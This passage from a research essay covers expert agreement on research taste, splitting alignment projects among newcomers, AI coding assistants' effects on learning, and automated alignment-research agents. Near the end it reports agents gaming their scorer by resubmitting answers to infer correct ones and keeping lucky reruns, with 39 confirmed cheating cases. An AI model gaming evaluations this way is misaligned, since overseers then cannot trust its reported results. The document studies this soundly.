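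| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for confident ones after it. Discussion alone didn't produce that rise, because agreement across all judgments fell slightly. The 68% also covers only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Still, the conversations seem to have helped the people who came out of them confident, since averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement.

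The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time and reading might have prevented these disagreements, about a third of the total, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. These differences are closer to what researchers mean by taste, and rereading the proposal wouldn't settle them.

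For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. These pairs are easier than the choices a research team usually argues about, because someone already saw a clear difference. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, and one of them supplied 38.

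The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed with the answers 60% of the time, and almost all the others did no better than chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten points. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. A team member replied that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

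Baig and colleagues didn't ask any newcomers to rate the proposals, so we don't know whether outsiders would have agreed less. They also didn't run the proposed experiments, so if the ten researchers all preferred a proposal that would have led nowhere, TASTE would still mark a model correct for preferring it.

### Agreement is not accuracy

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers' predictions with actual results. The team collected pairs of ideas that a published paper had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards. They asked 25 specialists in natural language processing which idea in each pair had worked better. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per prediction.

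The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%, so they may have had some skill. They were also not much better than chance at agreeing with one another. Each specialist agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide it.

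This is a hard test of taste, and in one way an unfair one, because both ideas in a pair had been good enough for somebody to publish or to use as a comparison. A researcher who can't tell which of two respectable methods will score higher may still be very good at spotting a hopeless one, and that may be the more useful skill when forty newcomers all have suggestions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes researchers more favorably, saying that they routinely form useful intuitions from patterns in earlier work, even though results are very hard to predict. Benchmark scores also don't measure how important the question is, which matters a great deal in safety research.

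### Is taste learned, selected or conventional?

Nanda thinks that people mostly learn research taste, although talent matters, and that a good mentor is the best way to learn it faster. A newcomer can describe ten ideas to a mentor in an hour and hear what is wrong with each, whereas testing one of them might take three months. He suggests guessing the mentor's answer first, then asking for the reasons whenever the guess was wrong. With one guess every working day, a newcomer would get 60 lessons in twelve weeks, compared with one from testing a single idea.

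The weakness of this method is that she learns her mentor's opinions, including the mistaken ones. If the specialists in the Wen study are typical, a mentor's opinion about which of two plausible methods will work better may be worth little. Mentors are probably more reliable when they know something specific, for instance that somebody tried the idea last year and never published the failure.

Some evidence suggests that people could learn research judgment directly from past results. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, picked the better of two research ideas only about half the time. After they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, it was right 77% of the time on newer pairs, so past results contain patterns that help predict success. A researcher who finished one project every three months would need 1,500 years to see 6,000 results. But people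 learn from far fewer examples than models do, and a team could show each newcomer 20 old pairs a day, revealing the winner after each guess. This would be easy to try, but no one seems to have published a trial of it.

Others put more weight on selection. MATS offered summer 2026 applicants an optional test of research taste, in which they evaluated an invented research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, covers 393 of them. When an applicant whom mentors ranked for a place was compared with one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score 63% of the time. The test therefore predicted rankings better than chance, but not reliably, and the usual score for skills and experience did about equally well.

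The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a brilliant engineer also has good taste. However, the applicants had all already passed a skills screen, which tends to weaken such correlations. The test also has an obvious weakness, since the 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the top group.

A test like this can't show whether research judgment is learned or innate, because applicants who did well may have learned it in an earlier job. The answer hardly matters to a crisis team, because if judgment takes years to learn, the team can only find people who already have it.

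Experts' taste may be partly convention. In the Wen study, experts often preferred the more mathematically complex idea even when it worked worse. Nanda describes fads in interpretability that lasted a year or so, including some he joined. An outsider who doesn't know what is fashionable might study questions that nobody else is studying.

Two studies of other sciences support this, though they are described here from general background without a cited source, so this account deserves less trust than the figures above. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied fields of biology and medicine in which a star scientist had died early. After the death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems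 that organisations had posted online for anyone to solve. People were more likely to submit a winning solution when the problem was further from their own field.

But the organisations in the online contests had already chosen the questions and could check the answers. The biologists and doctors who entered a field after its star scientist died were trained scientists, and the change took years. So there is decent evidence that outsiders can find new answers, and much less that they can find good questions within weeks. Nanda also thinks research taste from other fields often transfers badly and can bring unhelpful habits. He and the sceptics could both be right if outsiders produce more bad ideas than insiders but also a few ideas that no insider would have had.

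### Using newcomers' ideas within three months

For most projects in a crisis, an experienced person should choose the question and newcomers should do much of the work. A team can still collect the newcomers' own ideas with little effort. In their first week, before they learn what everyone else takes for granted, forty newcomers could each write down one thing that looks wrong and a test of it that would take at most two days. An experienced researcher who spent ten minutes on each could read all forty in under seven hours.

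Suppose she picks the five ideas she thinks are best. Because the experts in these studies agreed and predicted so poorly, the team should also test five of the rejected ideas, chosen at random. The ten tests would take one newcomer twenty working days, or five newcomers four days. If her choices do no better than the random ones, the team has some reason to trust her quick judgments less, though five of each is too few to prove much.

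Nobody can check a six-month project this way before committing to it. An experienced researcher will usually have to choose the project with only weak evidence that she will choose well. The team would be wise to spread its forty people over several directions, even if she is sure which one is best.

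## Which parts of alignment research can be handed to newcomers?

Within weeks, newcomers can build the data, write the code, run the experiment and look for errors in an empirical research project. An experienced researcher should decide what to measure and what the result means. She also has to divide the project into pieces that make sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest. Past attempts to divide projects this way mostly went badly.

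### Nine stages of a project

A supervisor who asks a newly arrived physicist to "look into deception" is assigning about nine jobs at once. The table lists them separately. Its entries are judgments about a typical experiment on a language model.

| Stage | What a newcomer needs | How to check the result | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the concern | Long familiarity with what could go wrong | Other experts try to argue against it | The worry is too vague to be wrong |
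| Make it measurable | The concern, with examples of what does and doesn't count | Try the measure by hand on a few cases | The number measures something nearby |
| Design the experiment | The measure and a list of rival explanations | Ask what each possible result would show | Two things change at once |
| Build the data | A specification and ten approved examples | Someone else works through a sample without the answers | Items are wrong, or all of one kind |
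| Write the code | The design, sample data and an acceptance test | Run it on made-up data with a known result | A bug changes the result without causing a crash |
| Run it | Accounts, a budget and the settings | Do a small trial and compare it with earlier results | Wrong settings or model version |
| Check for errors | Everything except the answer the team hopes for | Plant some errors and count how many they find | The checker stops once the result looks right |
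| Interpret | Knowledge of earlier work and of how models misbehave | Predict another result, then test it | The claim goes further than the experiment did |
| Write up | The results and a record of every decision | A stranger repeats the work from the text | The text leaves out what failed |

A supervisor needs only a day or so to supply what the middle rows require, but the first row and interpretation require judgment that develops too slowly for that. Whether a newcomer is ready for the second and third rows depends on the person. Someone who has designed medical trials will probably notice when an experiment changes two things at once, but may not know that a model can recognise a well-known test question from its training data.

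Looking for errors suits newcomers because a supervisor can measure how good they are at it. For example, she can plant five mistakes in a finished analysis and ask them to find whatever is wrong. If they find only two, then their reporting no errors in a real analysis is only weak evidence that it has none.

### What makes a research task delegable?

A task is delegable if someone can specify, do and check it without the expert doing most of the work. Alignment researchers have started to ask which problems are good to hand to AI systems, and three of their criteria apply to people almost unchanged.

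- Someone must be able to tell good work from work that only looks good. A few years ago, many newcomers took up interpretability and used methods that could account for perhaps 40–60% of what a model was doing in some behaviour. The results looked impressive and weren't wrong, but the part that matters for safety may lie in the last 1%.
- People must be able to work side by side. Experiments on how models behave often don't depend on one another. Theoretical work on the nature of intelligence tends to have one central problem that everybody has to wait for.
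- The work must break into short pieces. Twenty people can build twenty datasets side by side, but if each dataset takes two months, none of them will finish much within the short notice of a crisis.

Two more criteria matter less for newcomers. The first is how directly a problem contributes to making very powerful AI safe, which the expert who chooses the project should judge. The second is whether AI companies can easily see the point of the problem. This matters for AI labour because the companies will probably control most of it, but a volunteer can work on an unfashionable problem if her supervisor asks her to.

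Each newcomer also needs briefing, which takes the supervisor's time. If a task would take her three hours to do, two to explain and one to check, handing it to one newcomer saves her no time. If five newcomers attend the same briefing and do five similar tasks, she spends seven hours on work that would have taken her fifteen.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. He is writing about whether AI could safely take over alignment research, but the distinction also applies to people. The easiest work to check is what he calls "number go up", where a clear score shows whether the work has improved. Most experimental research has no single score, but researchers can test an interpretation by seeing whether its predictions come true. He puts most empirical alignment research in this second group, alongside biology and physics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy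 or an overall plan for AI safety, people can only think and argue, and he considers their record of settling such questions pretty weak.

A newcomer trying to raise a score can see her progress without asking anyone. A newcomer interpreting an experiment needs an expert to say which rival explanation to test next, but the result then helps show whether her interpretation is right. An expert checking a conceptual argument has to redo all the reasoning. Dividing up that reasoning may not help. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary crowdworkers could judge a new piece of string theory, even if the job were split into many small tasks.

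The work that can be handed to newcomers changes over time. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on some ideas about deceptive models that were once purely theoretical. Scores from experiments can mislead, however. A team could cut a model's rate of flattery to zero by making it rude to everybody, so someone with judgment still has to check whether the score reflects the change the team wanted.

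### Is the precise question the bottleneck?

If newcomers can do the middle of a project, the shortage may be of people who can do the beginning. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that alignment research is held up mainly by a lack of people who can turn a vague concern into a precise question and judge which directions matter. For example, "deceptive alignment" roughly means that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, but someone has to define it precisely enough to be confident that a test for it tests the right thing. Africa distinguishes this from specified work, such as running a set of benchmarks, and from open-ended technical work, such as designing a new evaluation.

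The evidence comes mostly from conversations and from Africa's own team, which explicitly says in three of its five research agendas that it hasn't found the right precise questions. The team describes strategic judgment as its core function, so it may notice this shortage more than others would. Africa admits that the quantitative evidence is thin, and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both for the view that a key shortage is smart people to carry out research and for the view that the main shortage is taste about what to pursue. The MATS interviews also seem to weaken Africa's case, since organisations wanted far more people to run experiments than to propose new directions.

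However, an organisation that needs fifty people of one kind can still be held up by the lack of one person of another kind. For example, one researcher might need ten days to make a project's question precise and thirty days to carry the project out, so defining the question takes a quarter of the time. If ten newcomers cut the thirty days to five, the project takes fifteen days, and defining the question takes two-thirds of that time. Another ten newcomers might save only two more days. Africa is therefore probably right about a crisis team with forty helpers, even if an ordinary team of five mainly needs more people to do the work.

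A team can find out in about an hour whether it is ready for newcomers by counting the experiments it has already specified well enough for a stranger to start. A team with thirty should take on people at once, but if it has only two, the expert would do better to spend the first week writing specifications than welcoming volunteers.

### Ten minutes each

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups tried to divide difficult thinking among many people who each knew little about the whole. They did this before language models could do much of the work, but all the participants were human, so the problems they had with briefings and hand-offs are still relevant.

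Two of the experiments tested factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a complex problem by splitting it into small parts that each make sense on their own. Alignment researchers hoped to build a powerful AI system out of many small steps that people could trust, and they first wanted to know whether people could work this way.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Each volunteer had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming puzzle before passing the shared notes and code to someone who had never seen the puzzle. The 103 programmers who took part worked for 48 hours in total, started 40 puzzles, and solved four.

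One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Relay players spent an average of 72 minutes in total on each puzzle, so lack of working time can't be the whole explanation. But the time was unevenly spread, and 15 puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

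Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone, and they think players might have improved with practice. One player's recollections are more useful than the totals. The player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without knowing what the puzzle is about. Goldhaber advises deciding first what each part should produce. For a newcomer's assignment, that might mean asking for "a file with 50 rows and these four columns" instead of "some test data".

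More explanation isn't always better. Goldhaber and Evans mention research in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that the theory made people stop experimenting too soon. This is one reason not to share the expert's favourite explanation with whoever checks the project for errors.

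### Judging an argument in pieces

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. Experts read film reviews and made claims about them, some true and some false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and backed those with short quotations, while another expert added quotations that might undermine them. Participants then rated single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

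The main analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 ratings. Participants who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. Splitting the argument into steps raised this to 69%. But the 69% depends on a scoring rule that Ought chose after seeing the data, and two other rules gave 59% and 55%. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step.

Ought analysed nine false claims that participants had accepted, and found that the arguments for eight of them were missing evidence. In one example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The supporting points were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both points sound right, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the argument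 connected the excitement to the politics. Participants didn't notice this gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because they could answer only with quotations.

Participants also rejected twelve true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of those rejections. This supports Africa's view that specifying the work is the hard part, although the subject was film reviews and the experts had little chance to get feedback.

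Longer arguments with simpler steps might work better, as Ought hoped, but each extra step gives participants another chance to reject a true claim. If they wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim survives a four-step argument 66% of the time and a twenty-step argument 12% of the time.

### A month of interpretability

Redwood Research gave people far more context in its Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a month-long programme that first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Participants tried to explain how small language models such as GPT-2 produce particular behaviours. REMIX is the closest thing to a rehearsal for a crisis, because Redwood wanted practice as well as results. It thought a huge collaborative alignment project might become useful one day.

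In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) asked for applicants who knew Python and linear algebra, and especially welcomed people with experience of empirical science in any field. Participants didn't need a background in interpretability. They spent the first week learning Redwood's tools, partly by programming in pairs, and then investigated models in small groups, with Redwood's staff directing the research by default.

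Redwood thought so many people could work at once because it had a new way to check their explanations, called causal scrubbing. Roughly, if an explanation implies that some part of a model doesn't matter for a behaviour, researchers replace that part's activity with its activity on a different input and check whether the behaviour persists. Redwood had expected work from a large group to be unreliable without a shared standard of evidence. But the method could only reject explanations, so a newcomer whose explanation passed every test still didn't know that it was right.

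Even a careful experimenter could also draw the wrong conclusion about a model. In earlier work, Redwood's researchers identified the parts of a model that seemed mainly responsible for a behaviour. When they removed the influence of those parts, the model did the task almost as well as before, because other parts compensated. Someone who expected a simpler mechanism might have concluded that the original finding was wrong.

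Redwood doesn't seem to have published how many REMIX projects succeeded. Critics later reported that it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, and that many projects had failed predictably because they had too little research mentoring. This is weak evidence because the critics relied on private conversations, though they had shown Redwood a draft and received corrections. They also said Redwood didn't plan to pursue this line of research for more than another six months. Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, had warned from the start that the team chose behaviours that looked easy to explain, and that most of what language models do might be harder to explain. So even well-run projects might have produced explanations of limited use.

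Researchers have since developed other shared standards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which outside teams tested interpretability methods on a common benchmark. Teams could look for the parts of a model that drive a behaviour, or try to translate its internal activity into features that people can understand. The organisers had already done the hard work of making the question measurable, so outside teams could score their methods from the start. Only three teams took part, submitting eight methods in total.

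Most current programmes, including SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, rely on mentors instead. The newcomer usually carries out a small project over several months, so she has time to learn the context that relay players lacked. A crisis team doesn't have months, but it can still give each person a few days to work on one clear product, and spend an hour at the start explaining what the whole project is for.

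### A study of flattery in ten assignments

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Africa counts designing a test for this as open-ended work, while Carlsmith lists the rate of sycophancy among the things researchers can track with a number. Both can be right, because researchers can measure the rate only after someone has designed the test. The study below and its times are invented.

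The expert worries that people will make bad decisions because a model praises their bad plans. She considers a warm tone harmless, so she decides to test whether the model mentions serious flaws. Her team will write 200 short plans with one serious flaw each, such as a plan to open a café that depends on every table being full all day. They will show the model each plan in two separate conversations, one in which the user claims to have written it and one in which the user says a stranger did. If the model mentions the flaw less often when the user claims to have written the plan, it may be flattering them.

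| No. | Assignment | Who does it | Days | Starts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide what counts as flattery | Expert | 1 | – |
| 2 | Design the comparison and try it on ten plans | Expert, with an engineer | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Write 200 flawed plans | Four newcomers | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Look for the flaws in one another's plans | The same four | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Write the program that runs the test | Engineer | 3 | 2 |
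| 6 | Write the marking guide | One newcomer, with the expert's approval | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Run the test | Engineer | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 8 | Mark the 400 answers | Two of the writers | 3 | 6 and 7 |
| 9 | Look for errors | A newcomer with no other part in the study | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | Interpret and write up the result | Expert interprets; the guide's author drafts the methods | 2 | 9 |

The engineer is also a newcomer, so seven newcomers work on the study. The expert keeps the first assignment, leads the second and decides what the result means. Assignments 3, 5 and 6 run in parallel. The study takes 16 working days, compared with about seven weeks for one person. The expert spends five days on it, plus time answering questions and reading drafts, which could easily double that.

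The markers shouldn't know which version of the conversation they are reading, but an answer that begins "Your plan" would tell them, so both versions should ask the model to refer to "the plan". The person checking for errors gets the raw answers and the program, but not the result the team expects. The expert could also swap the labels on one writer's 50 plans in a copy of the data to see whether the checker notices.

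The damage from a mistake depends on where it occurs, and a bad plan does little harm. If 40 of the 200 flaws are so obscure that the model never mentions them, a real gap of 15 percentage points will look like 12. The writers should catch most such plans in assignment 4, and the team can remove the rest and recalculate within minutes.

A mistake in the comparison takes longer to fix. For example, the version with the user's own plan might end "What do you think?" while the version with a stranger's plan ends "What's wrong with it?" The model would then find more flaws in the stranger's plans because the user asked for them. The plans would still be usable, but the team might have to repeat the run, the marking and the error check, which take six days.

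The worst mistake comes from the definition. The expert may be worried about reckless plans, but if most of the ten trial plans contain arithmetic errors, the writers will copy those instead. A model may correct a user's arithmetic without warning them against spending their life savings on a café. The study would then find no flattery, and every assignment after the second would look well done, but the team would have to throw away the plans, the answers and the marks, which amount to 27 days of newcomers' work. Each writer would see only plans that matched the examples, so, like Ought's participants, they would have little chance of noticing what was missing.

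The expert can guard against this by reading five plans from each writer at the end of the first day of writing and asking herself whether she would worry if a model praised them. The reading takes about an hour, and if her answer is no, the team has lost only one day of work.

Suppose the experiment works, and the model's feedback covers 80% of the flaws in strangers' plans but only 65% of those in users' own. The cause might be flattery, or an assumption that people already know the weaknesses of their own plans. The expert can distinguish between these explanations by adding a third version, in which the user claims to have written the plan and asks the model to assume that they haven't noticed any problems. The plans, the program and most of the marking guide already exist, so the newcomers could have the answer in two or three days.

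## Do AI assistants make newcomers useful sooner?

The flattery study needed seven newcomers partly to write 200 plans, program the test and mark 400 answers. AI assistants can now help with all of that. They let newcomers produce working results sooner, especially people who can't program well, but newcomers who rely on them heavily tend to understand less of what they have made. AI agents can also do many starter tasks alone, so newcomers are most useful if they can check the agents' work or have knowledge the agents lack.

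To judge whether an AI assistant makes newcomers useful sooner, we have to look separately at how fast they work, how much they learn, and whether they are still needed for the task. Suppose a chemist asks a coding assistant to run a benchmark on her first day and finishes in an hour instead of a week. She may not have learned how the benchmark works, so she might not notice if the score is wrong. And if she only typed the request, her supervisor could have done the task without her.

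### Who speeds up most?

The most encouraging result for newcomers comes from a study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which a company gave workers a tool that suggested replies during chats. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The tool had learned from past chats, especially those of the best workers, so it probably passed on some of their tacit knowledge. A safety team that faces a new model has no such archive of good answers to train a tool on.

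Coding assistants also seem to help newer staff most. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, three companies randomly gave some developers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Newer staff gained roughly three times as much as longer-serving staff. The average gains in these two studies come from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The other details are uncited background and deserve less trust.

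Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI can increase developers' output without helping them get more done, because it can make code longer or lead people to split one job into several. In their trial for METR, developers therefore listed their tasks before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. A newcomer's feeling that an assistant is helping is therefore weak evidence that it is.

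But these developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so an assistant could tell them little they didn't already know. The tools have also improved. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found signs of a speed-up, but considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

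| Study | People | Tools | Change with AI | Effect by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support workers | Built on GPT-3, from 2020 | 15% more issues resolved | About 30% for the least experienced, little for the most experienced |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | About 26% more output | 27–39% for newer staff, 8–13% for others |
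| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Early 2025, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time | All experienced |
| METR's follow-up | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | Late 2025 | 18% less time for 10 returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more); 4% less for 47 others (from 15% less to 9% more) | Median 10 years' experience |

The other 47 participants in METR's follow-up were new to the study but already had experience with programming and their projects. So neither METR trial shows how AI assistants affect newcomers.

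Most of this work also had a fairly clear right answer. Shen and Tamkin mention an exception, a study in which small business owners in Kenya got advice from GPT-4. The advice helped the stronger businesses but hurt the weaker ones. Deciding which advice to follow takes judgment, and a newcomer who asks an assistant which safety experiment to run may be in the same position as the weaker owners.

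### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin studied whether people still learn when an AI assistant helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. These programmers were a reasonable stand-in for experienced engineers who are new to a safety team's tools. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior.

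Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. On average, the assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes asking it questions. However, everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

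Scores in the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
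| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The two people in the last row took four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored more than twice as high. Two people are too few to prove much, and people who learn well may simply ask more questions. Still, asking questions takes so little time that a supervisor might as well require it.

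An AI assistant may save newcomers the most time on basics that have nothing to do with safety, so it would help a virologist with rusty programming skills more than a software engineer. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, several participants without AI struggled with ordinary Python, such as how to format text. Only 60% of that group finished, compared with 90% of those with the assistant. When Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints on Python in the main study, the clear difference in speed disappeared. But in the pilot, the people with the assistant learned much less about Trio.

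Shen and Tamkin used a chatbot and expected people to learn even less from an agent that edits the code itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent with 54 computer science students, who had to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. One group used the agent, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets of code. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code.

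Then both groups had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse.

The agent also hid differences in ability. Students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as the best-prepared students' code, but understood it less. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, similarly found that students who used GitHub Copilot to complete a task in an existing codebase didn't necessarily understand the code. So when a newcomer's program passes its acceptance test, a supervisor can conclude that it works, but no longer that the newcomer could fix it.

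Assistants may also reduce contact with experienced colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues as the source of answers about how to write something or which library to choose, though the juniors still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and design. This saves a busy supervisor many small interruptions. But developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they talked problems through with peers less when they programmed with AI. The laser builders whom Collins studied often learned about a crucial detail only because they were in the room with someone who knew it, and a newcomer may not know to ask an assistant about such details.

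In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Developers also described writing down what they know as instructions and standards for their AI agents. This is one hopeful sign for passing on tacit knowledge, because a team that has done this has already written part of a guide for newcomers. Nobody seems to have measured whether these instructions shorten ramp-up time.

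### Nine agents and a performance gap

Anthropic has also tried giving agents a whole research problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can label its training examples. Researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the two models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and the question was how much the strong model could learn despite the mistakes in the weak model's labels.

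The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score after training on weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered 23% of the gap, while 79.4% would mean it has recovered 97%.

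Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents could also invent new methods instead of only tuning existing ones.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. On a question with two possible answers, an agent could change its answer, resubmit, and see from the new score which was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. They also retrained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. In a separate test on maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and in another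 on coding, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

The results also didn't fully carry over to new problems. The best method worked on the maths and coding tests, but another successful method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

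A newcomer could not have done the agents' work in five days, but could have helped catch the gaming. Someone used to running clinical trials would probably object to scoring the same test hundreds of times and reporting the best result, even if they knew nothing about weak-to-strong supervision.

### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and reading one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on larger models.

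For comparison, the team recruited 28 researchers through Surge AI, a data company. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours to describe a training method in a web form. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

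However, the researchers could not test their ideas before they were scored. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea as written, so nobody could fix a small mistake. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This was harsh on untested ideas, whereas the agents could see such a failure and try again.

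The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. If 150 methods were all equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. With four or five human ideas per behaviour, it would be only about three points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the agents' and humans' scores as directly comparable, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

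But lack of practice runs may not explain everything. Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new groups of agents the human ideas as starting points and let them improve on those ideas freely, and these groups did no better than groups that chose their own direction. If people with two and a half years' experience add so little to this kind of search, newcomers probably shouldn't spend their first three months proposing training methods for problems that already have good benchmarks. The agents' work cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models.

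People still had to decide what to measure. When agents worked to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), they closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the result on another worse. A team therefore needs several good benchmarks for each problem, and somebody has to inspect them. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Newcomers could do much of that reading with a guide and a few worked examples.

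Chen and colleagues also checked all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. Two-thirds of those involved rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

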